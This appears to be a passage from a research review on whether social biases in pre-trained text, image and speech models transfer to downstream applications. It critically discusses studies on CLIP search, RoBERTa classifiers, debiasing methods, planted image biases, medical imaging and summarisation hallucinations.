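| Model | Average bias upstream | Average bias when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 25.72% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | 29.15% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 27.07% |
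| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 11.18% |

A company that chose the model with the lowest upstream bias score would have picked the one that was least biased downstream. But the other three models ranked differently downstream, and Llama 3 8B went from most biased upstream to second least biased downstream. The rank correlation across the four models is 0.4, compared with 0.94 or more across occupations within each model. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these data show that a strong correlation within models can coexist with a modest one across models.

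### Zero-shot image search

In a separate study from their comparison of 131 CLIP models, Ghate and colleagues tested zero-shot search with two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text. One experiment used 1,000 face images for each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women). Upstream, they measured how much closer each face was to the 25 most positive words in a dictionary than to the 25 most negative. Downstream, they retrieved the 500 closest sentences of the form "This is the word happy" and averaged human ratings of how pleasant the words were.

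Within each group, faces with more negative associations also tended to retrieve more negative words, with an average correlation of 0.81. Across all 114 analyses, which also covered searches for pictures, the correlation averaged 0.83. Of these analyses, 42 were baselines that did not test for social bias but checked, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 averaged 0.82, so the baselines had little effect on the average.

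Both measurements use the same distances, so the correlation between them could be trivial. If a face lies close to the most negative words in the dictionary, a search for the nearest words will return many negative ones. Ghate and colleagues argue that the correlation is not trivial because it varies between groups. When BLIP-2 searched for pictures using phrases that named a group, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men.

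That variation shows that the upstream score does not fully determine the search results, but the two measurements are still not independent. The overlap is not a problem for a search product, which does return the nearest items. However, it means the finding may not extend to systems that process CLIP's representations further, such as those of Ramos and colleagues. The correlations also compare faces within a group, so they do not measure how much worse the results are for Black women than for white men.

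Ghate and colleagues also report that larger models pass on more bias. For faces of white women, the correlation between upstream scores and search results was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model (about 150 million weights) and 0.88 in the larger (about 430 million). Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and a higher correlation means that upstream scores predict search results more closely, not that the results are more biased.

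### Mismatched and shared measurements

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that because earlier researchers used different metrics upstream and downstream, they could not tell whether the biases were unrelated or the metrics just didn't match. The gains from matching words in the studies by Katô and Miyao and by Cao and colleagues support this argument. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* also notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

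Conversely, measuring upstream and downstream bias on the same dataset can inflate the correlation between them. Orgad and colleagues found that an upstream metric correlated strongly with several downstream ones, but they had calculated both kinds of metric on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) calculated the upstream metric on WinoBias instead, the metric explained only 2.5% of the variation in downstream bias, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16.

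This result is consistent with either criticism. The original correlation may have been high because both metrics were affected by peculiarities of the same sentences, or the new one may be low because WinoBias measures a different bias from the one measured in the application. To tell which, researchers would need to measure the same bias upstream and downstream with different sentences, for instance by using half of the WinoBias sentences for each.

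Katô and Miyao used an upstream test with the same occupations and pronouns as WinoBias but none of its sentences, and the correlation between upstream and downstream bias still reached 0.83 to 0.91. So for coreference with frozen word embeddings, matching the subject is enough to produce a strong correlation, even without shared sentences. The hate speech results show that matching the words does not always produce one.

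Some mismatch is unavoidable in an upstream audit, because an auditor who does not know what customers will build cannot take words from the customers' test data. Cao and colleagues recommend choosing the upstream metric closest to the intended application. That is sensible advice for a firm with one application in mind, but of little help to the developer of a model with thousands of uses.

### Retraining or the unit of comparison

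The studies differ in what the researchers compared as well as in whether they trained anything for the task.

| Study | Trained for the task | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katô and Miyao, coreference | Network on frozen embeddings | Altered embeddings | 0.83 to 0.91 with matched words |
| Cao and colleagues, classifiers | Whole model | 19 models | −0.38 to 0.73 |
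| Cao and colleagues, writing | Nothing | 12 models | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| Ramos and colleagues | Connector between frozen models | Ten CLIP models | 0.61 at most |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, gender | Nothing | 40 occupations within a model | 0.94 or more |
| Ghate and colleagues | Nothing | Images or phrases within a model | 0.83 on average |

The strong results without training all come from comparisons within a single model. When Cao and colleagues compared different models without fine-tuning, the correlations were as inconsistent as those for their fine-tuned classifiers. Katô and Miyao, however, found a strong result in an application that they did train.

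Changing a model's weights does not necessarily change which occupations it is more biased about. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests in general. The upstream biases before and after tuning correlated at 0.99 across occupations in Mistral 7B and 0.98 in Falcon 40B, even though the average bias in Mistral 7B fell from 40.87% to 34.06%. Fine-tuning a classifier on thousands of biographies could have a larger effect, however, because, unlike instruction tuning, it trains the model on labelled examples of a single task.

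There is still good reason to expect a closer link under prompting. A developer who only writes a prompt supplies no fine-tuning data, so the bF term drops out of D = aU + bF and less can obscure the upstream pattern. A fair test would compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same models and occupations, using the same measure of bias. None of the studies in the table did this. In speech, the closest evidence is the SpEAT comparison, which used only frozen models and so cannot show what fine-tuning changes.

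A firm that prompts a language model can therefore expect occupations that lean towards men upstream to lean the same way in its product, unless the prompt strongly counteracts this. It has much less reason to expect the model with the lowest upstream bias score to produce the least biased product. Comparisons within a model can also show correlations after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues found them in their fine-tuned classifiers before altering anything, then ran experiments to test whether the pre-trained model was the cause.

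## Experiments that alter the pre-trained model

Several teams have altered a pre-trained model to test whether it causes an application's bias. In text, Steed and colleagues found that the application's bias changed little, while two other teams found that debiasing the model before fine-tuning made some applications fairer. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the fine-tuning data alone could have produced the bias.

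### Two classifiers built on RoBERTa

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to classify more than 400,000 online biographies into 28 occupations. The biographies contained no pronouns, so the classifier could infer gender only from other words, such as "mother". The second was to detect toxicity in just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, they tracked 50 identity words, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

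Upstream bias for an occupation was the difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse", corrected for how probable each pronoun was when the occupation was hidden. For an identity word, RoBERTa completed sentences about a person with that identity, and a second model scored how negative the 20 most likely completions were.

Downstream, they used the true-positive-rate ratio for biographies and the false-positive-rate ratio for comments. The printed formula for the second ratio does not match their description of it:

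P(T̂ = 0 | identity word, T = 1) / P(T̂ = 0 | T = 1)

They define T = 1 as a toxic comment, so the formula as printed measures how often the classifier misses toxic comments. Their text describes the opposite error, flagging harmless comments. The formula would match the text if 1 meant harmless and 0 meant toxic, so the labels are probably reversed. Their discussion of the results uses the definition in the text.

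The researchers altered RoBERTa in three ways. They replaced its weights with random ones, which removes the effects of pre-training. They added random noise to the embedding matrix, which holds the model's initial representation of each token. They also applied SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which representations differ by gender and subtracts γ times each representation's component along them. Setting γ to 1 removes this component, and larger values reverse its sign, so with γ at 50, a component of 0.2 becomes −9.8.

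This table shows how closely the biases after each change correlated with those of the unaltered model:

| Change to RoBERTa | Biographies, upstream | Biographies, downstream | Comments, upstream | Comments, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

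The first row is the main result. Randomizing the weights destroyed the upstream pattern, but the biography classifier still had nearly the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations. The biographies were therefore enough to produce most of the pattern in these gaps without pre-training.

Removing pre-training changed the comment classifier more. Its median bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not fall and may have grown. Its accuracy dropped from 94.3% to 67.4%, while the biography classifier's dropped from 86.3% to 80.4%. The figure of 0.64 therefore compares a good classifier with a poor one, and some of the difference may come from the poor one's general errors.

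SentDebias reduced the size of the upstream bias, but the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated at 0.87 with the original. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether that pattern transfers. It does show that a large fall in the average upstream bias need not reduce the downstream gap.

### Separating the model from the fine-tuning data

Before any alteration, upstream and downstream bias correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity words. Steed and colleagues used regression to test whether the fine-tuning data explained these correlations. For biographies, the model was

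log(true-positive-rate ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + adjustments for the test sentence and the version of RoBERTa.

For comments, they used the false-positive-rate ratio and the share of an identity word's mentions that were toxic. These are the results for the unaltered RoBERTa:

| | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream coefficient without the data variable | 0.043 | 0.569 |
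| Upstream coefficient with the data variable | −0.068 | 0.568 |
| Coefficient of the data variable | 0.485 | 0.657 |
| Variation explained without the data variable | 3% | 7% |
| Variation explained with the data variable | 50% | 29% |

In the biographies, the positive link between upstream and downstream bias disappeared, and even reversed, once the regression included the share of women in each occupation. This would be expected if both biases had a shared source. Across all the pre-trained versions, a 10-percentage-point higher share of women was associated with a 6.5% higher true-positive-rate ratio.

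The comment results do not support Steed and colleagues' conclusion that the fine-tuning data explain most of the correlation in both tasks. Adding the data variable left the upstream coefficient almost unchanged, so the pre-trained model and the fine-tuning data seem to contribute separately. Across all the pre-trained versions, an increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment went with a 3.7% increase in false positives, while an increase of 10 points in the toxic share went with a 6.3% increase. This comparison depends on the units, because an increase of 0.1 is one standard deviation of sentiment, but 10 points may be more or less than one standard deviation of the toxic share.

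The regressions also contain less information than their sample sizes suggest. The 140 observations for the unaltered biography model come from 28 occupations, each measured with five test sentences. An occupation's downstream bias is the same in all five rows, yet the significance tests treat the rows as independent.

### Cleaning the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues discarded biographies from the fine-tuning data until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The downstream biases hardly changed, correlating at 0.94 with the original ones, although they should have changed if the fine-tuning data determined them.

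They also removed comments that mentioned the identity words from the fine-tuning data. The correlation with the original biases was 0.99 when they removed only the toxic mentions and still 0.93 when they removed every mention. A classifier fine-tuned without any comments containing "gay" still associated the word with toxicity, so the association must have come from pre-training. This result is the paper's clearest evidence of bias transfer, although the paper is better known as evidence against it.

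### Two sufficient causes

The results are less puzzling if pre-training and fine-tuning data can each produce the same bias without the other. In this simplified example, an application is biased whenever at least one source is:

| Pre-trained model | Fine-tuning data | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Clean | Biased | Biased |
| Biased | Clean | Biased |
| Clean | Clean | Unbiased |

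A researcher who starts with a biased model and biased data sees no change after cleaning only the model or only the data. Fitting the earlier formula, D = aU + bF, to these results would give zero for both a and b, even though the two sources together cause all of the bias. The formula fails because it assumes that each source adds the same amount of bias whatever the other contains. The researcher has to clean both sources at once to find the effect.

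Steed and colleagues did this for comments. The figures are correlations with the biases of the original classifier:

| | All comments kept | Every mention of identity words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | 1.00 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Removing both sources eliminated the pattern (0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero), while removing either one alone left much of it. Without pre-training, the comments reproduced only part of the pattern (0.64, well below 1). But Steed and colleagues also found that a small number of mentions was enough to give a model with random weights the same biases as the pre-trained one.

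They ran no such combined test on biographies, which leaves two explanations for those results. Either source may be sufficient on its own, or the biographies may be the only important source and balancing the numbers of men and women may not have removed their bias. Even with equal numbers, male and female surgeons could still describe their work differently. Steed and colleagues similarly note that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences around them.

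Their conclusion that upstream mitigation is "mostly futile" in these cases is therefore reasonable advice for a firm whose own data contain the bias, but it does not imply that pre-training contributes nothing. Removing the bias from the firm's data may be equally futile if the pre-trained model still contains it.

### Debiasing during an earlier task

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that some debiasing survives later fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa on one task with a correction for bias, discarded the output layer and then fine-tuned the whole model on new data without any correction.

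One of their corrections, explanation regularisation, discourages the model from relying on chosen words. The researchers measure a word's importance φ by how much the prediction changes when they delete it. Training then minimises

prediction error + α × sum of φ² over the chosen words.

If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" changes a hate speech score from 0.7 to 0.2, φ is 0.5 and the word adds 0.25α to the penalty. If deleting the word doesn't change the score, it adds nothing. The other correction was adversarial training, as in the work of Madras and colleagues.

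Jin and colleagues included control models that received the same earlier training without the correction, to separate the effect of debiasing from that of extra training. The first three rows of the table show the sum of the absolute differences between each identity word's false-positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. The fourth row shows the percentage of tweets in African American English that the classifier accepted as harmless, and the last shows the WinoBias gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

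| Earlier training → final task | No earlier training | Ordinary earlier training | Debiased earlier training | Debiasing on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront posts → Gab posts | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab posts → Stormfront posts | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Tweets → tweets from another dataset (higher is better) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
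| Biographies → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not tested |

(Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.)

Debiasing accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement when both stages used Gab posts, but less than a third when the earlier and final posts came from different sites, where ordinary extra training produced the rest. The difference between 14.0 and 12.2 is also small compared with the standard deviation of 3.3 among the debiased models. The tweets are better evidence of transfer between datasets, because ordinary extra training made almost no difference there and the debiased models varied little.

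The coreference results show why a control with ordinary extra training is needed. Debiased training on biographies before the coreference task left the final system more biased than no extra training. But ordinary training on biographies increased the bias even more, so debiasing may have undone part of the harm that the extra training caused.

Freezing the debiased model to preserve the correction did not help consistently. In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, it improved the score from 12.2 to 7.8. In the tweet experiment, the classifier's acceptance of African American English tweets fell from 81.2% to 64.8%, and overall accuracy fell by about eight points. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and relies on simple, misleading cues.

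They also looked at why the correction could survive full fine-tuning. After explanation regularisation, the identity words had little influence on predictions. The gradient of that influence with respect to the weights was also small, so a small change in the weights would alter it little. The first steps of fine-tuning are therefore less likely to restore the old reliance on those words.

Jin and colleagues' results may differ from those of Steed and colleagues partly because SentDebias edits representations without teaching the model how to use them in a task, whereas Jin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify text without relying on identity words. Their results also show that two sources of bias are not always interchangeable, since the debiased models did not fully relearn the bias from the uncorrected final datasets.

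Correcting several biases in one model was less reliable. A model debiased on both Gab posts and tweets led to fairer classifiers for Stormfront posts and for a second set of tweets. With Stormfront posts and tweets instead, one version scored 21.3 on Gab posts, slightly worse than the 20.0 without earlier training.

### Balancing stereotyped answers

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea on the newer language models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. Their method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), trains a model to assign equal probability to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?"

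Suppose the model gives "women", the stereotyped answer, a probability of 0.6 and "men" a probability of 0.2. The training loss has four parts:

- The unlearning loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. It enters the total with a minus sign, so training makes the stereotyped answer less probable.
- The learning loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Reducing it makes the other answer more probable.
- The gap loss is (0.6 − 0.2)², or 0.16. It is zero when the answers are equally probable.
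- The normalisation loss measures how far the model's predictions on neutral questions have moved from those of the original model.

The total is

L = −λ₁L(unlearning) + λ₂L(learning) + λ₃L(gap) + λ₄L(normalisation),

where the λs set the weight of each part.

Without the gap loss, training can overshoot and replace one extreme bias with its opposite. In Gemma, the stereotyped answer's share of the two answers' combined probability fell from 0.807 to 0.000. With the gap loss, the final share was 0.454, but the gap loss does not guarantee balance. As the stereotyped probability approaches zero, the first term falls without limit, while the gap penalty cannot exceed λ₃. A balanced result therefore depends on the learning rate, the weights and when training stops. The researchers chose the settings that gave the smallest gap on a separate set of questions.

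They then used the models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk from records converted into text. In one version they froze the model and trained a logistic regression on its representations, and in the other they fine-tuned it with LoRA. The table shows results averaged across the three models. The equalized-odds score is the sum of the differences between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates.

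| Measure | Before FACU | After FACU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: gap between the two answers | 0.531 | 0.060 | −89% |
| Employment, frozen model | 0.273 | 0.256 | −6% |
| Income, frozen model | 0.298 | 0.289 | −3% |
| Credit, frozen model | 0.121 | 0.125 | +4% |
| Employment, LoRA | 0.284 | 0.266 | −6% |
| Income, LoRA | 0.338 | 0.307 | −9% |
| Credit, LoRA | 0.188 | 0.172 | −9% |

FACU usually improved fairness, but only slightly. Across three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness (demographic parity, equalized odds and accuracy gaps), it improved 24 of 27 results with frozen models and 23 of 27 with LoRA. Five of the seven exceptions were on the credit dataset, which covers only 1,000 people.

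The accuracy gap rose by only 0.001 in a sixth exception, also on the credit data, and by only 0.002 in the seventh, on the income data.

With LoRA, demographic parity and equalized odds each improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. If improvement and worsening were equally likely, eight or more improvements would occur about 2% of the time. The accuracy gap improved in seven combinations. Seven or more improvements would occur 9% of the time by chance, so this result misses the usual threshold for significance, although Arzaghi and colleagues state at one point that every fairness measure improved significantly. The nine results are also not independent, because they share models and datasets.

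The study lacks the control that Jin and colleagues used. Its downstream tests compare FACU models with untouched ones, so extra training on financial questions could explain part of the improvement. The results still support the weak form of the bias transfer hypothesis, but they give little support to the strong form, because removing nearly nine-tenths of the measured upstream bias reduced the downstream gaps by less than a tenth.

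Arzaghi and colleagues also balanced the task data by adding a copy of each record with the person's gender switched. For employment predictions from frozen models, the demographic parity gaps follow the pattern of two sufficient causes:

| Model | No correction | FACU only | Balanced data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
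| Phi-3 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.016 |

Each correction alone removed less than a quarter of the gap, while the two together removed about four-fifths. On the income data, however, both corrections together reduced the average gap only from 0.303 to 0.293, and with LoRA, adding balanced data to FACU did not narrow the employment gap further.

### Biases planted in image models

If Steed and colleagues saw so little change because the pre-trained model and the fine-tuning data were each enough to cause the bias, a bias in the pre-trained model should be easier to detect when the fine-tuning data do not contain it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) created this situation with images in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*

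In one experiment, researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained a classifier on the altered collection. They then adapted the classifier to other tasks, using pictures without the square. Finally, they added the square to test pictures that the adapted classifier had labelled correctly and measured how often the square made its answer wrong.

When the pre-trained layers were frozen, the square misled the adapted classifiers on every target dataset tested. Full fine-tuning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The remaining effect may be specific to ResNet-18, the network used in most of the experiments, because the square affected other network designs less after full fine-tuning.

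A simple linear classifier shows why clean data may fail to remove a bias. Suppose it scores a picture as

score = 2 × (pointed ears) + 3 × (yellow square).

During fine-tuning, each picture changes a feature's weight in proportion to that feature's value in the picture. If no picture contains a yellow square, the square feature's value is always zero and its weight stays at 3. Fine-tuning can completely change what the classifier has learned about ears, but adding a square will still raise the score by 3. Similarly, a text classifier fine-tuned on comments that never mention "gay" gets little direct evidence that the word is harmless. In a deep network, though, features share weights, so training on other features can alter the planted link.

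If this account is right, the fine-tuning data should include the square in pictures of every class, so that the classifier can learn to ignore it. When Salman and colleagues did this, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not remove all of it. Adding the square to more of the pre-training pictures made the pre-trained model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on how much of the bias transferred.

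A yellow square is a convenient test but has little to do with social bias, so the researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish old faces from young ones. The training set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then fine-tuned the classifier on three new sets of 10,000 faces in which age and gender were unrelated. One set contained only women, another had four women for every man, and the third had equal numbers of women and men.

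In all three cases, the resulting classifier depended more on gender than one whose original training data had been balanced. This was true with frozen layers and after full fine-tuning. Under full fine-tuning, balanced data had removed the effect of the yellow square, but it did not remove the link between age and gender.

Both stages of the face experiment used the same task, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the original bias, so a model trained on general web images might pass on less. But they also found that bias transferred from ordinary ImageNet models, in which they had planted none. Adding a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle to pictures strongly skewed the predictions of classifiers adapted from these models, but not those of classifiers trained only on the target data.

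### Changing the encoder in medical imaging

In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study, *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, Vaidya and colleagues replaced the whole encoder in models for cancer diagnosis and measured whether the performance gap between groups changed. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, they trained classifiers on two public collections of tissue images, mostly from white patients, and tested them on images from more than 4,300 patients.

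With standard encoders, the classifiers were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients. The gap was 3.7% for identifying types of breast cancer, 10.9% for types of lung cancer and 16% for predicting a mutation in brain tumours. Giving more weight to under-represented groups during training helped only slightly. Using foundation models as encoders narrowed the gaps further but did not close them.

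In this study, changing the pre-trained model narrowed performance gaps more than a standard downstream correction did. However, a better encoder can narrow such gaps without losing any of its associations with race. It may capture more of the detail that a classifier needs for patients who are rare in the training data. Some groups in the study were also small. Researchers at Harvard Medical School later found unequal performance by gender, race and age in several major pathology models, and reduced it with a framework called FAIR-Path.

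A foundation model can also have larger gaps between groups than an older system. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of detecting disease in chest X-rays, using 127,118 images from 42,884 patients. One used a frozen foundation model trained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. The other used DenseNet-121, a conventional network pre-trained on everyday photographs and then trained on the study's X-rays for this task.

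Performance here is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For classifiers built on the foundation model, performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower, in relative terms, for Black patients than the average across groups. Performance at recognising X-rays with no abnormality was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. The disparities were substantially smaller with DenseNet, which also performed better overall.

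Glocker and colleagues also looked for group differences in the main directions along which each model's representations varied. They found significant differences by sex or race in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for DenseNet. Adding three or five hidden layers to the classifier did not remove the disparities in diagnosis.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because Glocker and colleagues fine-tuned all of DenseNet's weights on the task but kept the foundation model frozen. They could not fine-tune the foundation model because its developer offers access only through an interface that returns representations. They could still have frozen DenseNet after its training on photographs, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the encoders and how much from the adaptation.

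## Experiments that alter the fine-tuning step

Fine-tuning can remove some of the bias left by pre-training, but its effect varies with the kind of bias and the content of the fine-tuning data. In image experiments, changing a modest share of the fine-tuning images removed much of the measured bias. In a speech study, fine-tuning made transcription more accurate but left the gaps between groups of speakers almost unchanged.

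### Gender associations in image classifiers

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied two kinds of bias. One is a spurious correlation, in which a classifier uses a person's gender to predict something else, such as whether they have bags under their eyes. The other is under-representation, in which the pre-training images lack some variety of an object. The researchers used a ResNet50 network and always fine-tuned all of its layers.

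To produce a strongly biased model, researchers pre-trained one network to classify celebrities' faces as male or female. They pre-trained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 faces to recognise each of 11 other attributes, and compared the false-positive rates for women and men.

The gender-trained network ended up more biased than the controls on four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased on the other seven. Bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to see than the attribute.

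The number of fine-tuning pictures also mattered. The gender-trained and control networks became about equally biased after roughly 512 pictures for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. But on a strongly skewed set of everyday scenes, the difference between the two kinds of network grew when Wang and Russakovsky increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 pictures to 10,000. They suspect that the network kept relying on gender because the skew made it such a useful clue.

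### Changing the mix of fine-tuning pictures

Wang and Russakovsky next tried to correct the bias by changing who appeared in the fine-tuning pictures. Their "correlation level" is the percentage of women among the pictures with a given attribute. The data contained equal numbers of women and men, so a level of 50% means no correlation.

For bags under the eyes, the researchers fixed women's share of the test pictures showing the attribute at 20% and varied that share in the fine-tuning pictures. If 500 fine-tuning pictures showed the attribute, for example, going from 20% to 30% would mean replacing 50 of the 400 men with women. The table gives results for MoCo, a network pre-trained without labels. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random picture with the attribute than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A negative difference means more false positives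 for men.

| Correlation level in fine-tuning | AUC, new pictures | Difference in false-positive rates, new pictures | AUC, reweighted pictures | Difference in false-positive rates, reweighted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as test) | 0.88 | −46 points | 0.892 | −45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points | 0.886 | −34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points | 0.86 | −17 points |

With new pictures, a shift of 20 percentage points removed nearly all of the difference and lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting, which makes some existing pictures count for more in training, was less effective but needs no new data. Larger shifts were needed when there were only 128 fine-tuning pictures.

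The same method also worked for recognising chairs in everyday scenes. Raising the level from 20% to 40% cut the difference from −2.4 to −0.2 points without lowering the AUC of 0.84, though the bias was small to begin with.

This is good evidence that a developer can correct a biased classifier, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning overwrites pre-training. At a level of 20%, the classifier learns from the fine-tuning pictures to link bags under the eyes with men, which may account for much of the 46-point difference. The earlier comparison between the gender-trained and control networks better isolates the effect of pre-training, because the networks differed only in that step.

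### Varieties missing from pre-training

To study under-representation, Wang and Russakovsky treated pairs of attributes as two varieties of one category, as "light hair" could cover blond and brown. They pre-trained one network on only the first variety and another on only the second, then fine-tuned both to recognise the whole category. The bias is how far the first network's AUC on the second variety falls below the second network's.

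When the two varieties were equally common in the fine-tuning data, the average loss over 12 pairs was 0.124 with 128 pictures and 0.036 with 1,024. The researchers then made the unfamiliar variety 10% of the positive examples and measured how far they had to raise that share for the first network to catch up with the second. At 30%, it caught up in six of the 12 pairs with 128 pictures and in eight with 1,024.

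They also tested household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from countries with a wide range of incomes. They fine-tuned on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street and the rest from a collection shot mostly in richer regions. A network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pre-trained on the more geographically diverse GeoDE scored 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%.

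That comparison makes the cheaper remedy look better than it is, since the GeoDE network would probably have improved with those pictures too. The accuracies are also low, given that an answer counted as correct if the object was among the network's top five labels. If there were only 15 possible labels, one for each object tested, random guessing would score 33%.

### Which pre-trained image models keep their associations

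In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six models on two ordinary image collections, without trying to correct any bias. They measured, for instance, whether a model represents a picture of a car as more similar to pictures of a car with a man or to pictures of a car with a woman. Their Bias Transfer Score is the rank correlation between these similarities before and after fine-tuning, so a score near 1 means that fine-tuning largely preserved their order.

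| Model | Pre-training | Score after COCO | Score after Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Labels, about 1 million pictures | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | Labels, about 1 million | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT | Labels, about 20 million | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | Captions, 400 million | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR | No labels, about 1 million | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo | No labels, about 1 million | 0.37 | 0.27 |

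Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models pre-trained with labels or captions on large collections keep more of their associations than models pre-trained without labels. The table only partly supports this. ResNet50, SimCLR and MoCo share an architecture and a set of pre-training pictures, but SimCLR kept about as much as ResNet50, while MoCo kept much less. The p-values also imply that each COCO score comes from only about nine pairs of image sets, so the 95% confidence interval for MoCo's score of 0.37 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8.

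Five of the six models kept less of their original pattern after fine-tuning on Open Images than after fine-tuning on COCO, a much smaller dataset. But less retention did not mean less bias. ResNet50 and SimCLR had a statistically significant tendency to link men with cars and women with fashion only after fine-tuning on Open Images. In MoCo, the link between men and surfboards disappeared, while the link between men and cars remained. These results measure the models' representations, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned models made more errors about women or men.

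### False nationalities in summaries

Language models that write summaries sometimes add details that are not in the article. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, used these additions to trace an association from pre-training to an application. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country, leaving the rest unchanged. When they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard "Naoki Tsukahara", the model's summary gave his birthplace as Tokyo, although the article still described him as French.

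The first experiment used the language model BART, fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The model gave the false nationality suggested by the name in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, compared with 13.1% for European names. Memorised biographies do not explain the difference, because names from outside Wikipedia produced a similar one (32% for Vietnamese names and 2% for French).

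Upstream, Ladhak and colleagues had BART complete sentences such as "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___". It gave the right country for 71.2% of Asian names and 54.5% of European ones. Across nationalities, this accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the rate of false nationalities in summaries. The upstream "bias" is therefore partly knowledge, which becomes harmful when the model relies on the name more than the article. The researchers suggest that some names are easier to link to a country, since Vietnamese points to one country while Swahili is a national language in both Kenya and Tanzania.

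The fine-tuning method made a large difference:

| What the developer trains | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Overall | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 12.9% | 36.4 |
| Adapter layers | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 35.1 |
| Last layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 32.6 |

Adapters halved the overall rate with little loss of quality. Training only the last layer reduced the rate further, but that model also copied longer passages from the article, which left less room for fabricated content.

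The methods that change the model least also produce the least bias, possibly because XSum is a noisy collection and models trained on it tend to add unsupported details. Full fine-tuning may strengthen this tendency, while pre-training determines which details the model adds. Ladhak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but false nationalities became rarer when they fine-tuned BART on two cleaner news collections. The link with upstream accuracy remained, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94.

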